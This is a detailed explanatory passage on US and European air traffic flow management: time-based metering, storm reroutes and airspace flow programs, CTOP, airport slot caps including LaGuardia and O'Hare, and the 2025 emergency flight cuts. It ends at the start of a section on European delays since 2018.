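There is better evidence that metering can help than of how much it has helped. NASA developed the first version, the Traffic Management Advisor, and later tested a version that coordinated several centers. Managers from the New York, Washington, Boston and Cleveland centers took part in tests for Philadelphia arrivals. In NASA's account, carried by SpaceNews, its principal investigator said the tests had shown the advantages of metering departures over existing techniques. *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor Operational Field Test Results* describes significant benefits from metering for arrival delay and the number of aircraft landed, but notes that only nine airports were using it, partly because the software was hard to extend to larger areas.

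The FAA expected modest benefits from TBFM. It forecast 2% less airborne delay for metered flights when airports were above 70% of capacity, and 5% less ground delay for metered flights that also faced miles-in-trail restrictions (Avionics Today, *FAA Deploys Next Generation Time Based Air Traffic System*, 2013). An FAA official later credited metering of airborne flights with cutting arrival delay by more than two minutes per flight at Newark and Atlanta (Avionics Today, *5 Ways NextGen is Reducing Flight Times*, 2015). Those two airports used this metering most, so their results may not apply elsewhere.

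MITRE estimated that smoother descents into Houston, which metering makes easier, would save airlines $6.1 million a year in fuel, near the bottom of its original range of $5.8 million to $16.7 million. MITRE also found that metering might be adding delay, but did not count the cost of that delay.

The Houston figures come from *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. By then, the FAA had spent more than 15 years and $675 million on tools for spacing aircraft by time. All 20 centers in the contiguous United States had TBFM, but they used it inconsistently, and the FAA had no way to measure whether it was working. At three of the facilities that auditors visited, the system was running but nobody was assigned to manage it.

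In a summary for fiscal year 2022, the FAA acknowledged that it did not adequately measure the system's benefits and tradeoffs, and planned new dashboards. To see whether metering was replacing miles-in-trail, it began tracking the "stringency" of restrictions, which is their duration in hours multiplied by the spacing in miles. A 20-mile restriction lasting four hours scores 80, as does a 40-mile restriction lasting two. The score does not include how many flights a restriction delayed.

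### Why controllers kept using miles

A miles-in-trail restriction is simple to use. Managers can agree on it by telephone, and controllers can see on the radar display whether two aircraft are 20 miles apart. To meet a crossing time, by contrast, controllers have to trust the software's prediction.

Controllers told the DOT Office of Inspector General that the timer showing how much delay remained was erratic, and that following it meant more work and more radio calls. At six of the seven centers visited, controllers reported that Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM) increased their workload. One reason was that they often had to deliver aircraft to one facility by time and to others by distance. In two safety reports, controllers wrote that switching from distance to time during busy periods had made traffic harder to manage, causing distraction and a loss of the required separation.

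The auditors chose facilities partly for their new or unusual uses of the system, so the figure of six out of seven is not a national estimate. But an internal FAA study in 2014 found similar problems and identified 45 improvements.

Training was also poor. The FAA had no national course on using the tools to sequence aircraft, so facilities taught their own staff, mainly on the job. In 2015, it introduced a 90-minute online course for controllers and a seven-day course for traffic managers. Each facility also had to adapt the software to its own airspace, and neighboring centers often chose different settings. As a result, the Oakland center could not rely on Los Angeles, Salt Lake City or Seattle to help space its arrivals.

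Storms upset the schedule because aircraft no longer fly the expected distances. A 20-mile detour at 480 knots makes an aircraft 2.5 minutes late, which is longer than the gap between places in the example. Facilities switched the system off in bad weather or ignored its times. The FAA had planned a function to continue metering during reroutes, but by 2015 had postponed it indefinitely. The agency blamed its budget, while MITRE considered the technology immature.

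Closer to the airport, controllers had no equivalent tool. At four of the seven approach control facilities visited, they complained that aircraft were bunching up on the new descent routes, and they had to direct some aircraft off those routes to keep them apart. The FAA had already abandoned two tools for this airspace, one of them after 11 years of development. In 2015, it planned to introduce a third starting in 2019, but by September 2022 that plan was on hold.

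### Deployment and replacement in 2026

TBFM is still in service at every center in the contiguous United States and at selected approach control facilities and towers. The FAA's *FY 2027 President's Budget Submission* requests $24.6 million for it, almost all to replace aging hardware and software.

The forecasting system that produces sector alerts is closer to replacement. In June 2026, the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software*). It covers Flow Management Data and Services, which will replace the Traffic Flow Management System, and an additional AI-supported tool called SMART. SMART looks for congestion before flights depart, so it could reduce the need for spacing in the air, but it does not do TBFM's job.

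Controllers' own displays and tracking software will take longer to replace. The FAA estimates that a common platform for its centers and approach control facilities will cost $6 billion, and it will need new connections to TBFM. The FAA expects to need about $10.2 billion for the wider automation phase, excluding buildings, but has no reliable cost estimate for its whole modernization, according to *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The FAA has not estimated when the automation phase will start or finish.

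The rollout of SMART has been much faster. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA introduced it around Washington on 21 September 2026 and announced 50 days later, on 10 November, that it was extending it to all 22 centers. Specialists review its recommendations and send them through the national command center to local managers, who decide whether to use them. The FAA credits it with helping to reroute 180 flights in those seven weeks, or fewer than four a day, and saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the first deployment until it answered questions about safety, training and a planned 90-day evaluation.

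## Routing and rationing traffic around storms

A thunderstorm can block routes through a sector and give the controller more work for each remaining flight. Pilots avoid the turbulence, hail and lightning in storms, so controllers have to guide them through the gaps. Scattered storms leave many gaps, but a solid line of storms can block every route between two regions. In the United States, traffic managers respond by sending some flights around the storms and limiting how many others may approach them.

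### Blocked routes and extra work

One way to estimate how many flights can still get through is to examine each route separately. Robinson, DeLaura and colleagues (2008), in *Initial Studies of an Objective Model to Forecast Achievable Airspace Flow Program*, describe a method developed at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. From measurements of rain and storm height, software estimates how likely pilots are to steer around each part of a storm. It then finds the easiest path within a corridor 40 kilometres wide and gives the route a blockage score from 0 to 1:

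Flights the route can take = (1 − blockage) × usual fair-weather traffic

Suppose three routes usually carry 30, 30 and 20 flights an hour, and storms give them blockage scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0. They can take 6, 15 and 20 flights, a total of 41 an hour instead of 80. In tests on three storm days in 2006 and 2007, well over half of the estimates for individual routes came within two aircraft of the actual 15-minute count. However, the tests used observed weather, and estimating from a forecast is harder.

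This method leaves out the controller's workload. To include it, Cho, Welch and Underhill (2011) added storms to the laboratory's fair-weather workload model in *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather*. Rerouting flights usually accounts for most of the extra work. Flights also spend less time in the sector, so handoffs come closer together. The remaining traffic has less room, which creates more conflicts.

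Welch and colleagues later estimated the extra time from 28 days of traffic at eight control centers. A rerouted flight took about 45 seconds of additional recurring work and 12 seconds of additional coordination. The model assumes that if storms block half of a sector, half of its flights need rerouting. For a ten-minute crossing, and leaving out conflicts, the average work per flight is:

Clear weather: 9 + 14 = 23 seconds

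Half the sector blocked: 23 + 0.5 × (45 + 12) = 51.5 seconds

The team's workload is limited to 80%, and 10% is set aside for background work, which leaves 420 seconds in every ten minutes for these tasks. That is enough for 18 aircraft in clear weather but only 8 when storms block half the sector.

Cho and colleagues tested their version on ZDC32, a busy sector of the Washington center. On 23 June 2006 and 21 August 2007, traffic reached the model's clear-weather capacity before the storms arrived, then fell roughly as the model predicted. The model fit both days best with 30 to 60 seconds of work per reroute. A former controller separately estimated that it takes 45 to 60 seconds to alert the crew, give the new route, check the crew's reply and coordinate with the next sector.

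The controller's estimate supports the task time, but the traffic counts are weaker evidence of capacity. Traffic may have fallen because managers had already held flights elsewhere, even if the sector could have taken more. The workload model also doesn't account for the direction of a storm line, even though a line across the main route could close it and a line of the same size parallel to the route may leave it open.

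Welch and colleagues also simulated a warning display that looked two hours ahead. It marked a sector blue when its estimated capacity was 50 to 75% of normal and red when capacity was lower. To prevent flickering, the software required up to three consecutive improved forecasts before removing a warning.

### Planning calls and playbook routes

The FAA's command center holds planning webinars every two hours, normally from 7:15 a.m. to 9:15 p.m. Eastern time. Weather forecasters, airline planners and managers from control facilities use them to agree on a plan for the day, according to the FAA's *Section 21. Operations Plan*. The planning team also prepares one for the next day.

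The plan can include triggers in "IF, THEN" form. For instance, if storms reach western Pennsylvania by 2 p.m., then flights from Chicago to New York will take a northern route. Agreeing on triggers in the morning saves time later, but managers must still contact every affected control center before acting on one.

Each center can add a severe weather avoidance plan, which sets out the routes and airspace it expects to lose and how it proposes to manage the traffic. The FAA's *Section 16. Severe Weather Avoidance Plan (SWAP)* lists the measures the command center should consider, in this order as far as possible: wider miles-in-trail spacing, weather advisories and reroutes, ground delay programs, airspace flow programs, and ground stops. Facilities must accept traffic that does not normally pass through their area. If storms reduce a route's capacity without closing it, they should use spacing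 restrictions to keep it available.

Many reroutes come from a published collection described in the FAA's *Section 22. National Playbook*. Each "play" covers a common situation and lists the affected airspace, the facilities involved and specific routes for their traffic. Because the centers have checked the routes in advance, they do not have to design detours while storms are approaching. A play takes effect once the command center has coordinated it with the affected facilities, and airlines receive an advisory listing the routes to use.

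An advisory can require a reroute, which airlines must act on, or recommend one, which they only have to consider. Under the FAA's *Section 20. Route Advisories*, an airline can still refuse a required route and instead accept a ground delay, divert to another airport or ask to stay on its original route.

Airlines should change a rerouted flight's plan themselves if departure is at least 45 minutes away. Otherwise, control facilities issue the new route. If the command center cancels a reroute, flights already assigned to it normally stay on it, so some may detour around a storm that has gone.

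### Delaying flights by airspace instead of by airport

Before 2006, the FAA often dealt with storms along a route by running ground delay programs at a few busy destination airports. Suppose storms over Pennsylvania block traffic from the Midwest. A program at Newark would delay flights from Chicago, but also flights from Miami that would never go near Pennsylvania. A flight from Chicago to Hartford could cross the storm area without an assigned delay.

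An airspace flow program avoids this mismatch. Traffic managers draw a boundary, set the number of flights that may cross it each hour, and assign take-off times only to flights that have filed a route across it. In the example, flights from Chicago to Newark and Hartford would wait, while those from Miami would leave normally. Managers order the queue by the same ration-by-schedule principle as in a ground delay program.

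The FAA can narrow a program by altitude and destination. *Airspace Flow Program* (2006), an FAA circular for pilots, gives the example of a boundary in western Pennsylvania for flights above 12,000 feet landing in the New York or Boston center's area. An airline can take a flight out of the program by filing a route around the boundary. If the new route crosses another program's boundary, the flight receives a delay similar to those of other flights crossing there at about the same time.

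The FAA credited the programs with an early success. AIN's *Expanded FAA program targets weather delays* (2007) reported that delays at major airports in the region fell 9% on bad-weather days compared with the year before, saving about $100 million a year. The agency then expanded the programs to 18 locations. But year-to-year comparisons also reflect differences in storms and traffic. AviationPros' *FAA Acts to Head off Cruel Summer for Fliers* (2007) reported 13% more late flights nationally in 2007 than in the same period of 2006.

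### Twenty storm days in 2007

Robinson and colleagues studied every use of the busiest program, FCAA05, between mid-May and mid-October 2007. It controlled traffic from the Great Lakes region to the Northeast. FAA guidelines suggested 75 to 85 flights an hour for a low weather impact, 65 to 75 for a medium one and 55 to 65 for a high one. The average program ran as follows:

| Event | Average time (UTC) |
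|---|---|
| FAA announces the program | 14:50 |
| Program starts | 16:50 |
| Storms develop | 17:10 |
| Storms are at their worst | 20:50 |
| Program ends | 23:30 |
| Originally planned end | 02:45 |

Managers usually set the rate too high for the worst weather. The rate planned for the third hour averaged 81 flights when the programs started, but the rate in force at the height of the storms averaged 74. An FAA manager told Robinson and colleagues that airlines resisted almost every proposed rate because they distrusted the forecasts and preferred to wait and see. To get agreement, the command center almost always started with a higher rate and cut it later.

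That compromise undermined the purpose of airspace flow programs, which were supposed to replace airport restrictions when storms blocked the routes. On 15 of the 20 days, the FAA also used those restrictions to delay or stop flights bound for New York or Philadelphia because of storms along their routes. The restrictions applied to departures from most US airports, including some with clear routes to the Northeast.

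Too many arrivals also disrupted departures. On about half the days in 2007 when storms affected New York traffic, controllers closed westbound departure routes to make room for arrivals that had strayed from their normal paths. Robinson and colleagues estimate that this happened about 30 times a year.

Detours also moved traffic into other programs. On 27 June 2007, storms blocked much of the airspace in FCAA05, and flights appear to have gone south through FCAA08. Traffic there stayed above the laboratory's estimate for about 11 hours. The route model had assumed normal demand, so it did not account for the flights coming from the north.

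The FAA may also have restricted traffic unnecessarily. Three of the programs lasted less than three hours and dealt with limited or disorganised storms, and Robinson and colleagues question whether they were needed. On 16 May, the storms weakened and managers raised the rate two hours after the program started. By then, some flights would already have lost time waiting. The study left out storm days without a program, so it cannot show whether holding off on a program would have worked better overall.

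### A 50-minute delay or a 25-minute detour

Suppose an airspace flow program delays a flight by 50 minutes on its direct route. The airline could instead file a detour that adds 25 minutes of flying but has no ground delay. The flight would arrive 25 minutes sooner but burn more fuel.

The choice depends on how much a minute in the air costs compared with a minute on the ground:

| Cost of an air minute, in ground minutes | Cost of the 25-minute detour, in ground minutes | Cheaper choice |
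|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 37.5 | Detour |
| 2 | 50 | Equal |
| 3 | 75 | Wait for the direct route |

An example in *Alternative Resource Allocation Mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (Estes and Ball, 2019) uses a ratio of two. At that ratio, the airline should wait if the delay falls to 35 minutes and take the detour if it rises to 65. In an ordinary airspace flow program, the airline's staff would have to watch the delay and refile the route themselves.

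CTOP, which the FAA added to its traffic management system in 2014, automates this choice. An airline submits several possible routes for a flight and gives each one a penalty in minutes of ground delay. Here the direct route would have a penalty of 0 and the detour 50. The software adds any assigned delay to each penalty and selects the route with the lowest total. One program can cover several boundaries, and the software can move flights back to shorter routes as conditions improve.

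### Why few airlines submitted route options

CTOP required a lot of preparation from airlines and the FAA, and its benefits were uncertain. By 2018 the FAA had used it in only a few tests, and most airlines were unwilling to take part, according to Kulkarni's NASA report *Model of Collaborative Trajectory Options Program Performance* (2018).

Airlines could also lose by listing every option. Suppose an airline's first flight faces a 60-minute delay and has a detour that the airline considers equivalent to a 50-minute delay. If the airline lists the detour, the software reroutes the flight and the airline loses that flight's place in the queue, possibly to a competitor. If the airline lists only the direct route, it keeps the place and can give it to one of its later flights, then file the detour for the first flight itself.

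Estes and Ball simulated four hours of FCAA05 traffic from 6 September 2016. They had little data on the cost of detours, so they generated the costs at random and repeated the test 100 times. The table shows the average cost per flight, in minutes of ground delay:

| Method | Before airlines make changes | After airlines swap places and reroute flights |
|---|---|---|
| Queue without route options | 185.8 | 25.1 |
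| CTOP, with all options listed | 27.4 | 23.4 |
| CTOP, with airlines withholding options | 44.1 | 22.5 |
| Best proposed method, with all options listed | 21.0 | 19.5 |

In the simulation, CTOP looks very effective until airlines make their own changes. After that, it saves only 1.7 minutes per flight compared with the ordinary queue, and withholding options saves slightly more, so an airline could reasonably decide that preparing lists of routes was not worth the effort. However, the simulation assumes that airlines rearrange their flights almost perfectly and that the detours always have room.

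The proposed method does better because it considers how rerouting one flight helps the airline's other flights, whereas CTOP compares only each flight's own costs. Suppose 60 flights an hour want to cross a boundary that can take 30, and every flight has a detour that adds 50 minutes. Under CTOP, no flight takes the detour until the queue reaches 50 minutes. From then on, every flight loses 50 minutes, half by waiting and half by taking the detour. If every second flight had taken the detour from the start, the others would have had no delay, and flights would have lost an average of 25 minutes.

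The method also borrows compression from ground delay programs, which gives airlines less reason to withhold routes.

Participation matters most for flights whose alternative routes carry a small time penalty. In Kulkarni's simulations of Newark arrivals, 11 flights submitted route options. When the average penalty was 9 minutes, the program saved 261 minutes in total, compared with 62 minutes when it was 22.5. Delay fell as more flights took part, but levelled off once enough of them could leave the crowded route. *Demonstrating Early-Adopter Benefits of Submitting Multiple Trajectory Options for Airlines* (Hodell, Brasil and colleagues, 2020) describes NASA's later attempt to win over airlines at a workshop.

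### Forecasts and tools in 2025 and 2026

A forecast can place a storm correctly and still give managers little help in setting an hourly rate. On four of the six days in 2007 when managers had to cut the rate during the program, the earlier forecast had put the storms in the right area with high confidence but had predicted only sparse coverage, and managers could not tell how many routes would stay open. Forecasts have since become longer-range and more detailed. Lincoln Laboratory's storm forecasts extended two hours ahead in 2007, and a system it used in 2010 extended eight.

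The US weather agency, NOAA, announced another upgrade to its aviation forecasts on 30 March 2026. *A Big Change for Air Travel* (2026) quotes NOAA officials as saying the extra detail could give pilots more ways around hazards. To choose a better flow rate, managers would also need software that converts the forecast into the number of flights each route and sector can take.

The FAA's next flow management system, Flow Management Data and Services, will use predictive models to plan "highly localized" detours around severe weather, according to the agency's *Modern Skies Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence*. Smaller detours could keep more normal routes in use, but planning them would require accurate forecasts of where the gaps in a storm line will be.

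Such tools would also have to predict where the diverted traffic will go. In 2025, Hoang and Delahaye designed a planner for both European regulations and American flow programs. It predicts the knock-on effects of delays but does not reroute flights.

SMART, the FAA's new AI-supported tool, does recommend reroutes, but it has not yet been through a summer thunderstorm season.

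## Capping airline schedules at congested airports

Ground delay programs and reroutes deal with capacity losses that last a few hours. They work less well when airlines schedule more flights than an airport can handle even in good weather, because the excess recurs every day. At a few airports, the FAA therefore limits airline schedules months in advance. It usually does this with slots, each of which allows an airline to schedule one landing or take-off in a particular hour or half-hour.

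### Why airlines overfill an airport

Suppose an airport can handle 75 movements an hour, or one every 48 seconds, and airlines schedule 80 an hour from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. Even without disruptions, the queue grows by five flights an hour. By 9 p.m., 70 flights are waiting, and the last of them has a delay of 56 minutes.

Now an airline adds one more flight at noon. The new flight delays each of the 720 flights scheduled after it by 48 seconds, a total of 576 minutes. If the airline operates a fifth of those flights, it bears about 115 minutes of the delay and its competitors bear the other 461, but it keeps all the revenue from the new flight. It also gains little by holding back, since a competitor could add a flight instead.

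A ground delay program would move the waiting to the gate without shortening the queue. Delaying flights clears a backlog only if there are quieter hours later, and this schedule is over capacity all day. Ration-by-schedule may even encourage overscheduling, because an airline with more scheduled flights gets more landing slots when the FAA rations them.

In its order *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2026), the FAA decided against relying on daily traffic management for the whole summer of 2026, calling that approach "unsustainable". Controllers would have had to cut or delay flights every day without considering the effect on competition, and passengers would have been less certain of their travel plans.

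### LaGuardia in 2000

In December 1968, the FAA issued the High Density Rule, which from 1969 limited hourly movements at five airports: LaGuardia, JFK and Newark in the New York area, O'Hare, and Washington National. The agency lifted the limits at Newark in the early 1970s but kept them at LaGuardia.

Congress allowed more flights at LaGuardia on 5 April 2000 with a law called AIR-21, which created two exemptions from the slot limits. One covered new or additional nonstop flights to small airports on aircraft with fewer than 71 seats. The other let airlines with little or no presence at LaGuardia hold up to 20 slots and exemptions. An airline only had to certify that it met the conditions, and the law did not limit the total number of exemptions.

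Airlines asked for more than 600 new flights a day. They were operating 53 of them in August, 192 by the end of September and almost 300 by 1 November, according to an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2000). The hourly averages below assume a 16-hour day:

| | Scheduled movements per day | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1,064 | 67 |
| 1 November 2000 | 1,344 | 84 |
| Airlines' plans for January 2001 | 1,395 | 87 |

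Delays rose much faster than traffic. LaGuardia had 3,108 delayed flights in September 1999 and more than 9,000 in September 2000, a quarter of all flight delays in the United States. The average delay that month was 43 minutes. As many as 600 flights were late on days with good weather and no other significant problems in the air traffic system, which suggests that the schedule was the main cause, although other conditions may have differed between the two Septembers.

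On 21 August, the airport's operator, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, first asked airlines to schedule their new flights outside the busiest hours. On 19 September, it announced a temporary moratorium on new flights, and in November it proposed a cap of 75 scheduled movements an hour. The FAA reviewed the figure and agreed that the airport could handle that many, at least in good weather. Six more places an hour remained for private, charter and military flights.

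The FAA subtracted the older slots in each hour from 75 to work out how many exemption flights could stay. That left room for 18 in the hour from 7 a.m. but only 2 in the hour from 5 p.m., and 159 in total between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. This implies that airlines had an average of 64 slots an hour before the law.

On 4 December, the FAA held a lottery for the 159 places. From 31 January 2001, these places replaced more than 200 peak-hour exemptions, although most of the affected airlines opposed the change, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA had planned to let regional airlines that flew under a larger airline's brand enter the lottery separately, which would have raised the number of entrants for small-airport flights from four to eight. Critics objected that this would favor the airlines that already dominated LaGuardia. The FAA accepted their argument in its final Federal Register notice and counted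 airlines that shared a brand as one.

The cap stopped the growth, but it was well above the hourly limit that applied before the law. In 2008, the FAA estimated that a cap of 71 slots an hour would reduce modeled delay by 41%. It adopted that cap in 2009 but let airlines keep the slots they already had. Since then, it has retired only slots that airlines returned or failed to use. Most hours therefore still have between 72 and 75 slots, according to the Federal Register's *Operating Limitations at New York LaGuardia Airport* (2026).

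### Past use, lotteries, auctions and fees

When the FAA caps flights at an airport, it must decide which airlines get the slots. It usually goes by past use, so an airline keeps a slot as long as it uses it enough. At LaGuardia the minimum is 80% over two months, so an airline with a slot on 60 days must use it on at least 48. This lets airlines plan routes, aircraft and crews well ahead. But it also favors the airlines that arrived first, and an airline may run a nearly empty flight to protect its slot. Airlines can lease or trade slots with the FAA's approval, but a newcomer has to find an incumbent willing to help a competitor.

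Lotteries give newcomers a better chance and are quick to organise. In 2000, the FAA held its lottery 25 days after issuing the first notice. However, a lottery doesn't account for how many passengers a flight would carry, and it may not give an airline the compatible landing and take-off times it needs. The FAA still uses lotteries at LaGuardia to reallocate slots that airlines have returned or lost. If the airport's capacity fell, the FAA would also use a weighted lottery to choose which slots to withdraw.

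An auction would give slots to the airlines that value them most. NEXTOR, a group of university researchers, considered auctions the natural market method for allocating slots once the FAA has defined them, and argued that well-designed markets encourage new airlines and price competition. However, a dominant airline may bid partly to keep competitors out, and airlines may not earn enough from flights to small cities to win slots for them.

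The FAA tried to introduce slot auctions in October 2008 with its *Congestion Management Rule for LaGuardia Airport*. Existing holders would have kept most of their slots. The agency would have auctioned a limited number each year and spent the proceeds on reducing congestion in the New York area. A federal appeals court suspended the rule, which was due to take effect that December, and the FAA later withdrew it.

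Congestion pricing needs no slots, because any airline willing to pay the fee can fly. AIN reported that in the early 2000s the FAA asked for comments on a fee of $350 to $700 per movement at LaGuardia's peak times. For the noon flight in the earlier example, a $700 fee would be about $1.50 per minute of delay the flight caused other airlines, probably much less than the delay would cost them. The same fee is $14 a seat on a 50-seat aircraft and $4.67 a seat on a 150-seat one. That would encourage larger aircraft, which carry more people per movement, but discourage the small-city flights that Congress had just promoted. The FAA would also have to guess how many flights a fee would deter, while slots let it set the number directly.

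### Emergency cuts in the 2025 shutdown

In November 2025, the FAA ordered every airline to cut the same percentage of its domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at 40 airports. Congress had not funded the government, and controllers had been working without pay since 3 October. In its *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025), the FAA cited voluntary safety reports, signs of stress in its safety data, and fatigue from unpredictable staff shortages.

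The FAA planned to reach a 10% cut within a week, but it never required more than 6%, as its *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025) confirms:

| From | Planned cut | Cut in force |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 4% | 4% |
| 11 November | 6% | 6% |
| 13 November | 8% | 6% |
| 14 November | 10% | 6% |
| 15 November | 10% | 3% |
| 17 November | 10% | None |

Airlines chose which flights to drop, but to protect regional routes, the FAA barred them from cutting more than 15% from any one operating company. It could fine a large airline up to $75,000 for each flight above its limit. It could also use airspace flow programs when a facility ran short of staff.

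Airlines cancelled more flights than the FAA required on some days and fewer on others. Cancellations peaked at more than 10% between 8 and 10 November, when the FAA required 4%, according to Travel Weekly's *FAA lifts emergency flight reduction order*. On 16 November, airlines cancelled only 0.25% of flights when the FAA required 3%, and the agency said it was looking into whether they had complied.

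Reports of staff shortages that triggered flow measures fell from 81 on 8 November to one on 16 November. The cuts may have contributed to this fall, but the shutdown ended on 12 November, which probably brought more controllers back to work. The Department of Transportation did not publish the safety data behind the decision, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether a cut was necessary or how large it should have been.

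### Limits in force in December 2026

The FAA now limits schedules at four large airports by temporary order. Washington National also has slots, under the older High Density Rule. The table lists the temporary limits, along with a measure that lets airlines leave some slots unused at LaGuardia, JFK and Washington National:

| Airport | Measure | Expires | Main reason the FAA gives |
|---|---|---|---|
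| LaGuardia | 71 scheduled and 3 unscheduled movements an hour | 28 October 2028 | Limited runway capacity |
| JFK | Hourly limits on scheduled flights | 28 October 2028 | Demand above the limits in several hours |
| Newark | 36 landings and 36 take-offs an hour | 30 October 2027 | Too few controllers |
| O'Hare | 2,708 scheduled movements a day | 30 October 2027 | Construction on the airfield |
| LaGuardia, JFK and some Washington National flights | Relief from the 80% rule | 30 October 2027 | Too few controllers |

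Who can end a limit depends on what caused it. At O'Hare, the city has to finish its construction work. At Newark, the FAA has to train more controllers, and until then airlines and passengers bear the effects of the agency's own staffing shortage. LaGuardia has both problems, so hiring controllers would end the relief there, but the cap would remain.

Temporary limits also tend to last. The FAA issued LaGuardia's current order in December 2006 to apply until it could write a permanent rule, and has since extended it ten times.

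#### The scheduling race at O'Hare

The last slot controls at O'Hare ended in October 2008. From then until 2026, the FAA reviewed airlines' seasonal plans and relied on the airlines to adjust them voluntarily. For the summer of 2026, airlines published schedules with more than 3,080 movements on peak days, 15% above the previous summer's peak. Only 56% of departures had left without delay that previous summer. United and American, which both have hubs at O'Hare, were competing for market share, and United planned the largest increase.

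The FAA had approved an earlier version of these schedules in November 2025, based on what the runways could handle. It later decided that the taxiways were a tighter limit because construction would close parts of them. In March, it called the airlines to meetings and proposed a limit of 2,800 movements a day, then 2,608. It settled on 2,708 after the city presented evidence that construction would cause less disruption than in 2025. Controller staffing had a smaller role, as one reason the FAA set quiet periods during the day, with half-hourly limits ranging from 30 movements to 84.

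The FAA divided the total in proportion to each airline's approved schedule for summer 2025. United objected that this method ignored a reallocation of gates in October 2025. The FAA replied that it manages runways, not gates, and that using the 2026 plans would encourage airlines to submit unrealistic schedules before any future cut. Spirit, a low-cost airline, had already cut its O'Hare flights by about half since 2024, so it wanted the two largest airlines to bear the reductions, but the proportional method did not single them out.

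The limit was due to start on 17 May, but the FAA moved the date to 2 June because airlines had already assigned some crews. In July, the FAA extended the limit for another year, saying that construction would continue through the summer of 2027.

#### Controller shortages around New York

Newark's limit dates from the spring of 2025, when staff shortages, equipment failures and runway construction together caused long delays (Travel Weekly, *FAA raises Newark flight cap to 72 per hour through late 2026*). The FAA first set it at 68 movements an hour and raised it to 72 that October. By the time of the 2026 extension, staffing was the main concern. The approach control facility in Philadelphia, which handles Newark's traffic, had 74 fully certified controllers against a target of 114, according to *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* (Ryan, 2026).

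The New York approach control facility, which serves LaGuardia and JFK, is even more short-staffed. The 80% rule pushes airlines to fly schedules that controllers there can't handle, so the FAA has partly waived it since 2023. Under *Staffing-Related Relief Concerning Operations at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport* (2025), airlines could return up to 10% of their slots at LaGuardia and JFK for a season and get them back afterwards. The FAA does not give the returned slots to other airlines, since the purpose is to reduce traffic. At Washington National, the waiver covers only flights to and from those two airports.

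In that 2025 notice, the FAA wrote that it did not expect to grant further broad relief after the summer of 2026. Eleven months later, it extended the relief for another year. Over that time, the number of certified controllers at the New York facility rose from 123 to 129, or 57% of the target of 226. The FAA considers 70%, or about 159 controllers, the minimum for handling the area's full traffic efficiently. At that pace, the facility would need more than four years to reach 70%, though it had 76 trainees in 2025 and the number of certified controllers could rise faster as they qualify. The FAA expects to reach 70% sometime after 2027.

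### Effects on delay, fares and competition

Small changes in traffic can have large effects on delay when an airport is nearly full. The FAA estimated that without the New York relief, airlines would have flown 8.8 to 11% more flights in the summer of 2024 than in the summer of 2022, and delay would have risen by 53 to 65%. That is about 6% more delay for each 1% more traffic. The estimated 41% reduction in delay from LaGuardia's lower cap implies an even steeper effect. Both estimates come from models the FAA used to justify its own limits, but the surge at LaGuardia in 2000 fits the pattern.

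Results from the recent caps are harder to interpret. About 75% of Newark's arrivals were on time under the 2026 limit. In *United CEO Scott Kirby on FAA's Newark Final Order* (2025), Kirby said that the airport was "running better than ever", but a runway had also reopened since the spring. At O'Hare, American said that the limit had prevented worse disruption in a summer of thunderstorms and long taxi times (ABC7 Chicago, *FAA extends flights limits at Chicago's O'Hare airport through October 2027*, 2026). Both airlines have an interest in the outcome, since United has most of the flights at Newark and the O'Hare limit held back American's main competitor.

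The effect on fares is less certain. Fewer flights should raise fares if the number of seats also falls, but airlines can replace two small aircraft with one larger one. The FAA expects airlines that return slots in New York to use larger aircraft where possible. A member of the public asked whether the O'Hare limit would raise ticket prices. The FAA replied that it shared the goal of accessible fares and that the limit was temporary, but gave no estimate. A fair estimate would also count what passengers save by avoiding delays and missed connections.

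Caps protect incumbents when the FAA allocates flights by past use. *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the New York relief makes this worse because airlines can keep slots they don't use while competitors can't get in. The FAA has a good reason not to lend those slots to other airlines, since that would bring back the traffic it is trying to remove. It could still make room for newcomers by permanently withdrawing some slots from incumbents and reallocating a smaller number by lottery or auction. But the incumbents would then lose valuable rights because the FAA had too few controllers.

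## Running European airspace with too few controllers since 2018

When a European control centre has too few controllers, it opens fewer sectors, and the Network Manager delays or reroutes flights that exceed the remaining capacity. Nobody caps in advance the number of flights that airlines plan through Europe's high-altitude sectors. In the United States, the FAA can cut an airport's schedule months ahead when it is short of controllers, as it has around New York.

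### From a missing team to a regulation

A centre that is one team short usually combines two neighbouring sectors under a single team. Maastricht averages 3.3 controllers per open sector, so it could have to close a sector if three people are off sick.

Suppose a centre normally opens four sectors, A to D, each of which can take 40 entries an hour. One morning it can staff only three, so it combines C and D into one sector that can take 45 entries an hour.

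| Sector | Capacity per hour | Expected entries, 10:00–11:00 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| C, if open separately | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| D, if open separately | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| C and D combined | 45 | 54 | 9 |

Eight flights cross both C and D, so the combined sector has 54 expected entries instead of 62. A and B have nine spare places between them, but flights through C and D can't use those places without changing route. Local flow staff therefore request a regulation of 45 entries an hour.

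By 11:00, nine flights are waiting. If demand then drops to 36 flights an hour, the queue clears at noon. Over the two hours, an average of 4.5 flights are waiting at any time, for a total of 540 minutes of delay that four open sectors would have avoided. If demand had stayed at 54 flights an hour for three hours, 27 flights would have been waiting and the last would have been delayed by 36 minutes.

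At this point, small changes in capacity have a large effect on delay. If the combined sector could take 50 flights an hour instead of 45, the delay would fall from 540 minutes to about 154.

### Delay since 2018

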